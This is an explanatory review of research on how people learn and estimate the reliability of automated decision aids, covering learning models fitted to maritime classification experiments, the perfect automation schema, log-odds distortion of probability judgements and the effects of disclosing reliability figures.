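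A change-point model assumes that people keep their estimate until they have good reason to think it is wrong. Gallistel and colleagues proposed it in 2014 on the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The learner first tests whether recent outcomes are compatible with the current estimate. If they are not, the learner considers whether the aid changed at some point and, if the evidence is strong enough, discards everything before that point and starts counting again. The learner can also delete a change it had previously accepted. The estimates stay flat for long stretches and then jump.

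In an experiment by Gallistel and colleagues, participants' estimates did move in such steps. But the slider stayed where the participant had last left it, so only changing an estimate took effort. Forsgren and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023, allowing for this, and found that delta rules could explain them best. In the maritime experiments, the slider returned to 50 before every answer, so repeating an estimate took as much effort as changing it. This removes the bias towards repeating an estimate but may bias answers towards 50, since people tend to stay too close to a number they have just been shown.

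The eighth model assumes that the student never learns anything and gives the same estimate throughout, apart from noise. It serves as a baseline.

### Which model fits best?

A model with more adjustable parameters can fit almost any series of answers more closely, so Strickland and colleagues compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter. They added up the students' BICs within each condition, and a lower total is better.

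The two-rate delta rule had the lowest total in seven of the eight conditions. In the start-low condition it came second to the model in which students recall one outcome with recency-weighted probability. That exception was largely due to one student who answered idiosyncratically, and when the researchers left this student out, the two-rate rule came first there too. It also came first when they allowed for a general tendency to distort probabilities. The ordinary delta rule came second in five conditions. It could not match both the large effect of the latest outcome and the slow drift of the estimates over many vessels, because it uses a single learning rate for both.

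The counter assumes a fixed reliability, but it fit poorly even in the condition where the aid stayed at 75% throughout. Its total BIC there was 1,122 points worse than that of the two-rate rule, while the baseline with no learning was 981 points worse. The students were therefore reacting to recent outcomes even though the aid's reliability was not changing. They had no way of knowing this, and reacting to recent outcomes may be sensible with an unfamiliar machine.

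The average slow learning rate was between 0.01 and 0.04 in every condition, so one outcome moves the slow estimate by at most a few percentage points. The average fast rate was mostly between 0.2 and 0.45. The starting estimate averaged between 58% and 78% in conditions where students knew nothing about the aid, and between 77% and 84% where they had heard that it was 90% reliable. These starting values shouldn't be taken too literally, because they differed by 20 points between the two conditions of the first experiment, although the students had no information that could have led them to expect different reliability. Strickland and colleagues noticed that the model exaggerated the difference between the groups on the first vessel.

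A slow learning rate is enough to explain why a bad phase leaves a mark. Under a delta rule, the expected gap between the estimate and the true rate shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with each vessel. Using the average starting value (84%) and slow rate (0.04) from the large-drop condition, the slow estimate would on average go through these values:

| Point in the experiment | True reliability | Expected slow estimate |
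|---|---|---|
| End of the first phase | 90% | 89% |
| End of the drop | 30% | 42% |
| 40 vessels after recovery | 90% | 81% |
| 80 vessels after recovery | 90% | 88% |

Forty vessels into the recovery, the learner's estimate is still 8 points below where it stood before the drop, even though the learner updates by the same rule after successes and errors. If people differ in how fast they learn, the group average recovers even more slowly, because the slowest learners' estimates have barely changed. The same lag leaves the learner overestimating the aid by 12 points at the end of the drop. A lag can explain why people underestimate an aid that has improved. It can explain underestimation of an aid whose reliability has been constant only if people started with low expectations and have not had time to correct them.

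In the X-ray task of Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2015), people who expected more of automation were more sensitive to changes in its reliability. Expectations may also affect how people learn, which would explain this result. The beta-binomial model and the delta rule do not generally predict it, because in both an expectation only sets the starting estimate, and its influence fades with experience. At a learning rate of 0.2, an early error lowers an estimate of 95% by 19 points and an estimate of 70% by 14, but a correct answer raises the higher estimate by less, and after a few dozen outcomes the two are practically the same. If the result holds up, people with high expectations probably also have a higher learning rate, perhaps because they pay more attention to a machine they think is worth using.

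### How much do people differ?

Most students did not learn by the two-rate rule, even though it had the most support in the group totals. Strickland and colleagues also identified the best model for each student, and counted the result as conclusive if the evidence favoured that model over the runner-up by a factor of at least 3.2. The result was conclusive for 83% of students. The table shows the lowest and highest share of these students for whom each model was best in any of the eight conditions.

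| Model | How the student arrives at an estimate | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Two-rate delta rule | Slow correction, with a fast one when the two diverge | 17–48% |
| Delta rule | Correction by a fixed fraction of the prediction error | 5–22% |
| Change-point model | Counts since the last apparent change | 4–37% |
| Recall of one outcome | Recent outcomes are more likely to come to mind | 0–26% |
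| Recall of the last outcome or the average | One or the other, at random | 0–17% |
| Beta-binomial | Counts everything equally | 0–9% |
| Contingent sampling | Recalls what followed similar sequences | 0–4% |
| No learning | Gives the same estimate throughout | 4–47% |

No model won a majority in any condition. The differences between conditions are tentative because each had only about 30 students and the standard for a conclusive result is low. That standard, a factor of 3.2, corresponds to a BIC difference of about 2.3 points, which a few odd answers could produce.

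Still, some of the pattern makes sense. The change-point model did best, at 37%, in the start-high condition, where the aid's reliability fell from 95% to 55%, an obvious change to detect. The model without learning did best, at 47%, in the small-drop condition. The aid there was 90% reliable for three quarters of the session, and the students had heard this figure at the start, so someone who kept repeating it would have been nearly right. Other students who fit this model may not have been trying. The researchers had already excluded 20 people who gave long runs of 0%, 50% or 100%, or who left the slider at 50 more than half the time.

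These differences make average learning curves misleading. If thirty people each change their estimate once, abruptly, at different times, their average changes gradually, just as it would if each person had learned gradually. Similarly, when the average estimate moves half as far as the automation's actual reliability, it may be because some people noticed the change and others didn't.

It is also unclear how long the students would have kept learning this way. They saw at most 160 vessels each, whereas the experiments that support the change-point model tend to include thousands of outcomes per person. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experienced operators may come to behave as that model describes, because they have little reason to revise a settled opinion until something notable happens. The students also had no other tasks, whereas operators with several might stop keeping track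 of the aid when they are busy and fall back on their previous estimate.

### Learning when an aid fails

In the maritime experiments, the aid's errors were unrelated to the type of vessel, but outside the laboratory, errors usually depend on the case. A doctor may learn, for example, that a diagnostic program does poorly with certain symptoms. A delta rule that keeps only a single estimate of the aid's reliability cannot represent this knowledge.

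In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues built a model that stores individual episodes, using ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making. They compared it with 16 people who had searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, a person chose one of two helpers to provide an arrow meant to point towards the target. An automated assistant gave its arrow at once but was right on 70% of trials. A human commander was always right but took five seconds. Before choosing, people saw how old the assistant's data were, how many sensors they came from, or both. The assistant failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor.

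The model stores each trial as an episode consisting of the cues, the choice and the outcome. The strength of a memory depends on how often and how recently the episode occurred. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, give the formula as

*A*ᵢ = log(Σ *t*ⱼ⁻ᵈ) + noise,

where *tⱼ* is the time since the *j*-th occurrence of episode *i*, and *d* is a decay rate, which they left at its standard value of 0.5. When a new trial comes up, the model adds to this strength a score for how closely the stored cues resemble the current ones. It then forms an expectation by blending the stored outcomes, with more weight on the stronger and better-matching episodes. It can therefore expect success from an assistant with three sensors and failure from the same assistant with one. To get an overall reliability estimate,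 the researchers ask the model for a blend without specifying any cues.

In a delta rule, the weight of an outcome shrinks by a constant factor per step, so at a learning rate of 0.2 an outcome 100 steps back has practically no influence. In the ACT-R model, the strength of an episode declines as a power of time, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Before the logarithm is taken, an episode 100 time units old still has a tenth of the strength of one that is one unit old. Blending can make the decline steeper, but old episodes keep some influence for much longer than in a delta rule. A phase of poor reliability would therefore have a lasting effect on this kind of learner too.

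After each 143-trial condition, people estimated how often the assistant had been correct. The table compares their average answers with the model's. The last column shows how often the assistant was reliable on the trials where the model chose it.

| Cues shown | People's estimate | Model's estimate | Assistant reliable when the model chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 77% | 77% |
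| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% | 79% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% | 82% |

Blaha and colleagues describe this as overestimation, since the assistant was right on 70% of all trials. But people saw the assistant's arrow only when they had chosen the assistant, and they used the cues to choose it when it was likely to be right. The model made these choices about as well as the people did. When chosen, the assistant was right closer to 80% of the time, and the estimates from both the people and the model are near that figure. The students in the maritime experiments saw every recommendation and whether it was right, so their estimates could not be skewed by which trials they saw.

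The match between people and the model is encouraging, especially because the researchers did not tune the memory parameters, but this was not a demanding test. The assistant's reliability was the same in all four conditions, so any model that learned the experienced rate would have come close. Strickland and colleagues did not include the ACT-R model in their comparison, and it might predict successive estimates better or worse than the two-rate rule.

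Lebiere and colleagues also used the model to simulate an adversary sabotaging the assistant. One simulation spread the extra failures at random over the session, and another put the same number in the first third. Averaged over the four cue conditions, the model's final reliability estimate was 78% with scattered failures, 82% with early ones and 80% with no sabotage. By the end, the early failures no longer lowered the estimate, but they had a more lasting effect on behaviour, since the model chose the commander more often after early failures than after scattered ones. The simulations had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people would respond in the same way.

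### Can recency explain underestimation?

With a constant learning rate, recency does not explain underestimation. An error lowers the estimate much more than each correct answer raises it, but the estimate need not stay too low.

Suppose the aid is right with probability *p* on every trial, independently of what went before. Write *m*ₜ for the average of a delta learner's estimate after *t* trials. The average outcome is *p*, so the delta rule gives

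*m*ₜ = *m*ₜ₋₁ + α(*p* − *m*ₜ₋₁).

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives *m*ₜ − *p* = (1 − α)(*m*ₜ₋₁ − *p*), and therefore

*m*ₜ − *p* = (1 − α)ᵗ(*r*₀ − *p*).

Because 1 − α is less than 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the estimate settles on average at the true rate, whatever the learning rate and starting value. For an 80% reliable aid and a learning rate of 0.2, an error lowers an estimate of 80% by 16 percentage points and a correct answer raises it by 4, but correct answers are four times as frequent, so the gains and losses cancel on average.

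Recency makes individual estimates erratic. Once the estimate has settled, its standard deviation is √(α*p*(1 − *p*)/(2 − α)), or about 13 points in this example. Estimates average 64% right after an error and 84% right after a correct answer, so an experimenter who always ended a session with an error would find underestimation in people who have no lasting bias.

The derivation doesn't carry over to the two-rate rule, even though both of its learning rates are constant. Strickland and colleagues say that the only bias in their models is the one students start with, but switching between the two estimates can add another. Suppose the aid is 75% reliable and the slow estimate has settled at 75%. The fast estimate cannot exceed 100%, so it can never be more than 25 points higher, but after an error or two it can be 40 points lower. With a threshold of 31 points, the learner therefore switches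 to the fast estimate only when it is too low. If the slow estimate stays at 75% and the fast learning rate is 0.44 (the average for students in the constant condition), the average answer is roughly 70%. For an aid that is right half the time, the upward and downward switches balance and the bias disappears. The best-fitting model therefore predicts that students will keep underestimating good aids somewhat, by perhaps five points, because of the threshold and the upper limit of the scale.

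Noise in the answers also lowers the average estimate, because the scale ends at 100%. Strickland and colleagues assume that a student's answer scatters around the underlying belief within the limits of the scale. They estimated this scatter at between 10 and 16 points in most conditions. With a scatter of 14 points, a student who believes that an aid is 90% reliable will answer 84% on average. If the student believes it is 75% reliable, the average answer will be only about one point too low.

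A larger underestimate would follow if people learned more from errors than from correct answers. Let the learning rate be *a* after a correct answer and *b* after an error. The estimate *r* settles where the average gain equals the average loss, *pa*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)*br*, which gives

*r* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If errors count double (*b* = 2*a*), the average estimate for an 80% reliable aid is 67%, and further experience does not correct it. The shortfall is 8 points at 90% reliability, 13 at 80% and 17 at 60%, so over this range it grows as the aid gets worse. The switching and the noise, by contrast, do most harm to the estimates of fairly good aids. None of the eight models has a separate learning rate for errors, so their fits cannot show whether the students had one.

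## Why do the estimates fall below the true rate?

Ordinary learning from experience can explain an estimate that is a few points too low, but not much more. An estimate stays well below the true rate if people give the automation's errors more weight than its correct answers, but that leaves open why they would. Alternatively, people's beliefs may be roughly right, and they may distort them when converting them into a percentage. Human factors researchers have mostly pursued the idea that people give errors too much weight.

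### The perfect automation schema

The usual explanation is that people hold a perfect automation schema, a ready-made set of expectations that machines work without error, so each error comes as a shock and weighs heavily. The same people expect humans to make mistakes, so they forgive a human adviser more easily. Zhang and colleagues still mentioned this explanation in 2025, but only as a possible cause of underestimation.

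The idea comes from experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. About half the photographs contained one. A computer routine called the contrast detector also classified the soldier as "present" or "absent".

In an experiment reported in *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) told half the students that they would get the contrast detector's verdicts and the other half that they would get the previous participant's. They told both groups that this adviser was not perfect. Before they began, the students expected an average of 14 errors in 200 trials from the machine and 46 from the person. This implies reliabilities of 93% and 77%, where guessing would give about 50%.

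These students expected the machine to be very good but not perfect. Other people may expect less. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry in which people had negative expectations of automation. Students in the maritime experiments who knew nothing about the aid also seem to have started with lower expectations. Some of the difference may come from how the question was asked, since a student who predicts 14 errors in 200 trials has not necessarily worked out that this means 93%.

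High expectations alone would make people overestimate an aid. Suppose a student expects 93% reliability, gives this expectation as much weight as 20 observed trials, and then sees the aid get 32 out of 40 right. If the student counts everything equally, the estimate is (18.6 + 32)/60, or 84%, which is four points above the actual 80%. *A Framework of Automation Use* includes a "bias toward automation" that raises perceived reliability above actual reliability. The schema can explain underestimation only if errors lower the estimate enough to more than offset the effect of high expectations.

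### Do errors weigh too heavily?

Errors do seem to lower trust a lot. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, describe three further studies with the soldier photographs. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises earlier research as showing that failures lower trust much more than successes raise it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people who used an aid to identify and manage faults in a system they were supervising. The aid's failures affected both their trust and how carefully they checked its advice more strongly than its correct recommendations did.

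However, when the aid is good, an error should have a larger effect than a correct answer. For an unbiased learner who uses a delta rule, the effect of an error is four times as large at 80% reliability and nine times as large at 90%. To show that people give errors too much weight, a researcher would have to find larger ratios than these in estimates of reliability, since trust ratings have no true value to compare with.

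In the 2003 studies, the researchers also made the most direct attempt to weaken the schema, by telling some students why the aid might err. These students did not lose trust in the same way. This makes sense if the schema is at work, because someone who knows that a machine fails in certain circumstances no longer expects it to be perfect and is not shocked by an error.

But the explanation also increased trust and reliance when the aid's performance did not justify them. It seems to have made the aid look better regardless of its quality, perhaps because a machine sounds well understood when someone can explain its failings. If the explanation had only removed an exaggerated reaction to errors, it should have brought students' trust closer to the level the aid's performance justified. An experiment could test this by explaining the errors of a poor aid and a good one and asking for percentage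 estimates of both aids' reliability. If the explanation corrects a bias, both estimates should move towards the true rate, but if it makes any aid look better, estimates for the poor aid should end up too high.

### The schema and the choice to ignore an aid

Researchers introduced the schema to explain how people use aids, and others only later applied it to reliability estimates. In 2002 Dzindolet and colleagues published three experiments with nearly 275 students, and the results seemed to conflict. Students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. The researchers reconciled the two results by assuming that students expected perfection from machines and turned against them when they saw errors. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it because of these experiments, so the same experiments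 can't independently test it.

The students' own reasons for ignoring the aid suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *A Framework of Automation Use* describes earlier experiments in which students gave their own answer to each photograph before seeing the aid's. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and they had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid performed far better than they did, 81% still chose their own.

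The researchers had told these students how many errors they and their adviser had made, so the students did not need to estimate anything. Only 23% of participants in one experiment justified neglecting the aid by saying that they trusted it less than themselves. Others felt that they should be paid for their own work, which one wrote seemed "more 'fair'". Such moral reasons were more common among students with a human adviser (44%) than among those with an automated one (17%). People can therefore refuse a machine's help for reasons unrelated to how reliable they think it is.

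The order also mattered. In another experiment, the students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, and they relied on it too much. Their error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, and this held whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. It is hard to see why showing the answer a few seconds earlier would turn neglect into excessive reliance if people's use of a machine depended mainly on their disappointment with its imperfections.

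### Errors on easy items

An error may lower a user's estimate of an aid's reliability more when the user could easily have avoided it. If an aid misses a soldier standing in plain sight, the user may doubt that it can spot one behind a bush. This reasoning works well for people, who usually fail at hard problems if they fail at easy ones, but less well for machines, which can fail on an item for reasons a human would never notice.

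Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested the effect of errors on easy trials in two experiments in which participants looked for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the other, it made either misses or false alarms, either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones.

In both experiments, participants whose aid made easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials than participants whose aid made only difficult errors. They also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

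The participants turned down advice where they needed it. In the experiment where the aid missed only easy targets, it did better on difficult targets than the aid they would have trusted more. Suppose two aids each make 20 errors in 50 easy and 50 difficult trials. The first makes all its errors on difficult trials, so it is right on 100% of easy trials and 60% of difficult ones. The second makes ten errors on each kind and is right on 80% of both. A person who can handle the easy trials alone should prefer the second aid, even though its errors on easy trials make it look incompetent.

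This could help explain why underestimation is common in the laboratory. When experimenters place errors without regard to difficulty, as in the maritime experiments, many fall on items that participants can do themselves. If participants find 70% of items easy, an aid that makes 20 errors will make about 14 on easy items. If these errors lower the estimates, underestimation should shrink or disappear when an aid fails only on difficult items. The higher accuracy ratings for aids with human-like errors in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* fit this prediction.

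The main weakness of this explanation is that the 2006 findings concern trust and agreement rather than estimates of reliability. People may distrust an aid that gets easy cases wrong and still keep a fairly accurate count of its errors. The maritime data would allow a better test, because students rated their confidence in each classification before they saw the aid's. If the explanation is right, their estimates of the aid's reliability should fall further after it misclassifies a vessel they had classified confidently and correctly than after it misclassifies one they had found difficult.

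### A worse aid alongside

People often work with several automated systems at once, and their opinion of one may affect their opinion of another. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, examined this with a simulated search and rescue mission. Ground robots searched an office building while participants watched for things such as an unconscious civilian or a bomb. Participants received recommendations from two teammates, whom they believed to be two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots.

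Participants adjusted their trust and reliance to each teammate's actual reliability. But when one teammate was more reliable than the other, each one's reliability also affected how reliable participants thought the other was and how much they relied on it. Ross had expected a poor aid to damage the reputation of a good one. The size and even the direction of the effect depended on what kind of teammates they were.

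Misjudging how much two aids differ in reliability would lower the estimate for only one of them. If people judge the aids to be more alike than they are, they underestimate the better one and overestimate the worse one. For example, they might put a 90% reliable aid at 85% and a 60% reliable aid at 65%, and their average error would be zero. If they exaggerate the difference, they make the opposite errors.

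Spillover also can't explain the standard finding, because participants in most of these experiments work with a single aid. They could carry over a low opinion from the software they use at home, but the perfect automation schema assumes that people start with high expectations, and a low opinion should fade as they gain experience with the aid.

One of Ross's results fits the schema poorly. After a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendations if they thought it was human than if they thought it was a robot. If people forgave humans but expected machines to be perfect, participants should have agreed less with the robot.

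### Pulling answers towards the middle

The remaining explanations have nothing to do with machines. When people estimate probabilities and proportions of any kind, they often give answers that are less extreme than the truth. A common way to describe this distortion uses log odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 90% reliable aid has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and the log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. In the linear-in-log-odds model, which Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney applied to many kinds of judgement in 2012, the log odds of the answer are a straight-line function of the true log odds:

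log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = γ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + (1 − γ) log(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)).

Here *p* is the true rate and *r* is the answer. The slope γ determines how strongly people distort the rate, and the fixed point *p*₀ is the one rate between 0 and 100% that they report correctly. There is no distortion when the slope is 1, but when it is below 1, people's answers for all other rates in that range shift towards the fixed point.

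Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the fixed point is 50%. The log odds of 50% are zero, so the last term disappears. For a 90% reliable aid, the true log odds are log 9, or 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, or odds of 3.74 to 1, so the person would estimate 79%. The table compares this distortion with the undistorted estimates of people who count each error twice, which is one way to model a bias against machines.

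| True reliability | Answer pulled towards the middle (slope 0.6) | Answer if errors count double |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 90% |
| 90% | 79% | 82% |
| 75% | 66% | 60% |
| 60% | 56% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 38% | 18% |

For a 90% reliable aid, the two columns differ by only three points, which is too little for an experimenter with 30 participants to detect. At 60%, they differ by 13 points. Below 50%, people who pull their answers towards the middle would overestimate the aid's reliability, while people who are biased against machines would underestimate it by an even larger fraction of its true rate.

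If people count each error twice, their estimate of the odds that an aid is correct will be half the true odds, however reliable the aid is. On a plot of estimated against true log odds, this lowers the line by log 2 and leaves its slope at 1. The distortion towards the middle changes the slope. A researcher could therefore fit a single line to estimates of several aids that cover a wide range of reliability, and see how much of the underestimation comes from each effect.

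The fixed point may not be 50%. In a task with six possible answers, such as the vessel classification, people's estimates might gravitate towards one in six, the rate at which random guesses are correct. With the same slope of 0.6, they would then report a 90% aid as about 61% reliable and a 30% aid as about 25% reliable. Underestimating a 30% aid therefore doesn't prove a bias against machines. The slope is the better test because it shows the distortion wherever the fixed point lies.

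### Sliders, inattention and missing feedback

Details of the experiment can have the same effect. With a slider that starts at 50%, as in the maritime experiments, a student who stops a tenth of the way short of the intended answer will report 86% instead of 90%, and 32% instead of 30%. Experimenters can easily check for this by starting the slider at different positions for different participants and comparing their answers.

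Participants who pay no attention shift the average in the same way. If one in ten answers at random over the whole scale, their answers will average 50%, and the group's average for a 90% reliable aid will be 86% even if everyone else is exactly right. The median would barely move, so comparing it with the mean gives some indication of whether a few careless people caused an underestimate. Another check is to use an aid that is always right. Carelessness and the slider would both pull the average answer below 100%, but the log-odds distortion and extra weight on errors would not, because the log odds are infinite and there are no errors to weigh.

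A larger distortion can arise when participants get no feedback and judge the aid by how often it agrees with them. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the aid is right with probability *a*, the participant is right with probability *s*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

*as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

In a two-choice task, if the aid is right 90% of the time and the participant 70%, they agree on 66% of trials. A participant who blames the aid for every disagreement will underestimate its reliability by 24 points, even without any prejudice against machines. An aid that is right only 30% of the time would agree with the same participant on 42% of trials, so the participant would overestimate it. Judging an aid this way therefore pulls estimates towards 50%.

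With six possible answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so participants agree with the 30% reliable aid about 25% of the time, which underestimates its reliability. If the aid and the participant tend to fail on the same items, they agree more often and the aid seems more reliable. A participant who doubts their own answers may not count a disagreement as the aid's error. Without feedback, the direction of the bias therefore depends on the task and on self-confidence. Experiments that give feedback after every trial, such as the maritime ones, largely avoid this problem.

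### Bias against machines or a general habit?

Most of the evidence for underestimation comes from aids that are right between 75% and 90% of the time. In this range, a bias against machines and a tendency to give estimates near the middle of the scale predict similar answers. Researchers could separate these explanations by including aids that are wrong more often than right. This works best in tasks with many possible answers, where an aid that is right 30% of the time is still better than guessing. In a two-choice task, participants could do well by always doing the opposite of what such an aid recommends, and might come to regard it as useful.

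The 30% phase in the maritime experiments came right after a 90% phase, so slow learning alone would leave estimates too high. A cleaner test would use a separate group whose aid is right 30% of the time from the start, with enough trials for their first impressions to fade.

Even groups that start at 55% or 60% are informative, though less so, because giving errors double weight would lower their estimates much more than a pull towards 50% would. Wiegmann and colleagues had such a group, and separate figures for it would be more useful here than the general finding that people underestimate imperfect aids.

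The same learning model fitted the maritime data best with or without the log-odds distortion, but this is only weak evidence about how strong the distortion is. Two of the eight models could not sensibly include it, and fits with the extra parameters sometimes gave implausible results.

The other way to test whether people judge automation differently is to compare a machine with a human adviser. Ideally, both would give the same advice on the same items, differing only in label, and participants would answer the same question about the percentage reliability of each. A tendency to give estimates near the middle of the scale would lower both estimates equally. The perfect automation schema predicts a lower estimate for the machine, at least once participants have seen several errors.

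Existing comparisons of human and automated aids mostly measure how people use advice, and their results conflict. The 2002 experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues found more neglect of automated aids than of human ones. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar pattern. Participants had an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement with a measure of its certainty, and that would be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. They used it poorly, while pairs of human collaborators combined their judgements much more efficiently. But two people working together differ from a person with an aid in more than whether the partner is labelled human or machine, so this comparison can't isolate an attitude to machines.

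Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants underused both. Together with Ross's finding that an obvious error counted against a human teammate more than a robot, this makes it doubtful that people are harder on machines in general. They may prefer their own judgement to any adviser's, even when they know how often the adviser is right.

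## Does telling people the reliability correct their estimates?

Telling people how often an aid is right is the simplest way to correct their estimates, but it does not always work. Before they use an aid, people expect about the reliability they were told. Experience then moves their estimates away from that figure, but so slowly that a false figure can still distort them four days later. Even people given a true figure can end up with estimates that are too low. A stated figure can also raise trust without making it more accurate.

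### Three introductions to the same aid

The most direct evidence comes from *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers described the 75% reliable warehouse aid to participants as 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Participants used the aid in a dual-task scenario, over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

At the start, each group expected the aid to be about as reliable as it had been told. The group told 60% underestimated the aid's reliability throughout both experiments. The estimates of the group told 90% did not differ from the true rate after the first day.

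Barg-Walkow and Rogers conclude that low expectations have long-lasting effects. The results don't establish that low figures have a more lasting effect than high ones, because a general tendency to underestimate reliability would produce the same asymmetry. Zhang and colleagues report that even the group told the correct figure underestimated the aid's reliability.

Suppose people treat the stated figure as if it were worth 100 trials of experience. Suppose also that they give errors slightly too much weight, so that an aid with a reliability of 75% looks like one with 70%. After *n* trials, someone who heard a figure of *s* per cent will give an estimate of

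(100*s* + 70*n*) / (100 + *n*).

| Trials so far | Heard 60% | Heard 75% | Heard 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 100 | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| 300 | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| 900 | 69% | 71% | 72% |

All three groups learn in the same way here. After 300 trials, the group told that the aid was 90% reliable estimates its reliability correctly, while the group told 60% is still more than seven points too low. The first group is right by coincidence, because the inflated figure and the extra weight it gives to errors cancel out at that point. With more experience, it would underestimate the aid like the others.

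Comparing the groups with each other is a better test of how long a statement's effect lasts, because any bias they share cancels out. In this example, the difference between those who heard 60% and those who heard 90% starts at 30 points and shrinks to 3,000/(100 + *n*) after *n* trials. An experimenter who measures the difference after a known number of trials can solve the same formula for the weight, which is the number of trials of experience that the statement counted as.

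If a designer exaggerated an aid's reliability to offset users' underestimation, users would overestimate it most at the beginning, when they have the least practice at catching its errors.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences in how the groups used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience. A 30-point difference in stated reliability therefore affected people's opinion of the aid for days but had little effect on their behaviour.

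### Description and experience

Research on gambling choices suggests that people will respond differently to a probability they are told and one they learn from experience. When a gamble has a 5% chance of a large loss, people who read the probability tend to choose as if the loss were more likely than it is, while people who learn by trying the gamble repeatedly tend to choose as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. It occurs partly because small samples often include no rare events.

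Applied to automation, this suggests that someone who reads that an aid is wrong 5% of the time will be too wary of it, and that someone who learns from using it will not be wary enough. The second prediction is compatible with the finding that people underestimate an aid's reliability after using it, because the gap concerns what people choose, while underestimation concerns the number they give when an experimenter asks for one, and a person could give too low a number and still act as if the aid never failed.

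Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, looked for the gap in two experiments on phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into giving away things like passwords. Participants judged emails with the help of an automated detector. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether participants read a description of that reliability, and whether they got feedback on their choices. They measured trust subjectively and objectively. Chen, Proctor and Li (2016), in *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, explain that the subjective measure is a rating of how trustworthy the warnings were, and the objective measure is whether participants complied with them.

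Feedback improved the calibration of trust on both measures, while the description increased only subjective trust. This difference is hard to explain by users seeing too few cases to encounter an error, since Chen and colleagues present their result as extending the gap from rare events to common ones. Perhaps a percentage is hard to apply because it describes the detector's whole record, while the user has to decide about one email. Feedback shows directly how decisions of that kind turn out.

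Describing an aid's reliability, like explaining its errors, may make good and bad detectors alike look better, so an increase in trust isn't necessarily a correction. Du and colleagues describe one of the 2002 experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues with photographs of soldiers. After 200 photographs, half the students learned how many errors their adviser had made, and they rated the adviser's performance more favourably than the other half did. This was a correction if the uninformed students had underestimated the adviser, as people often do. The difference appeared with human advisers as well as automated ones, so learning the error count didn't just remove a prejudice against machines.

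### Which figure to disclose

Studies that disclosed an aid's reliability reached conflicting results, and Du and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the studies disclosed different figures. Walliser and colleagues told people working with four drones how often the drones' target recognition was correct overall, and these people performed better. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told participants how likely a signal from a combat identification aid was to be correct, which improved trust and reliance. Bagheri and Jamieson told people what share of faults an automated monitor would correct, using phrases like "slightly under 100%", but found no benefit compared with an earlier study whose participants lacked this information.

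The last kind of figure, a hit rate, is hard to apply because the chance that an alarm is genuine also depends on how common targets are, as in the airport scanner example.

Du and colleagues compared the figures directly by dividing the 60 students in their drone experiment into three groups. One saw the detector's overall accuracy. Another saw its predictive values, which are the chance that an alarm was right and the chance that a silence was right. The third saw the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. The students first practised calculating their group's figures from an example until they got them right, and the figures stayed on display throughout the experiment.

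In the table, accepting an alarm or a silence means that the student acted on it without looking at the photographs. Students could score up to 15 points per trial, 10 for tracking the circle and 5 for detecting people.

| Detector | Figure on display | Trust (0–100) | Alarms accepted | Silences accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Overall: 74% | 53 | 32% | 47% | 10.58 |
| Weaker | Alarms right: 54%; silences right: 92% | 53 | 18% | 84% | 10.97 |
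| Weaker | Hit rate: 87%; correct rejection rate: 69% | 59 | 33% | 38% | 9.93 |
| Better | Overall: 90% | 77 | 58% | 80% | 12.15 |
| Better | Alarms right: 78%; silences right: 97% | 72 | 48% | 91% | 12.22 |
| Better | Hit rate: 93%; correct rejection rate: 89% | 70 | 55% | 60% | 11.38 |

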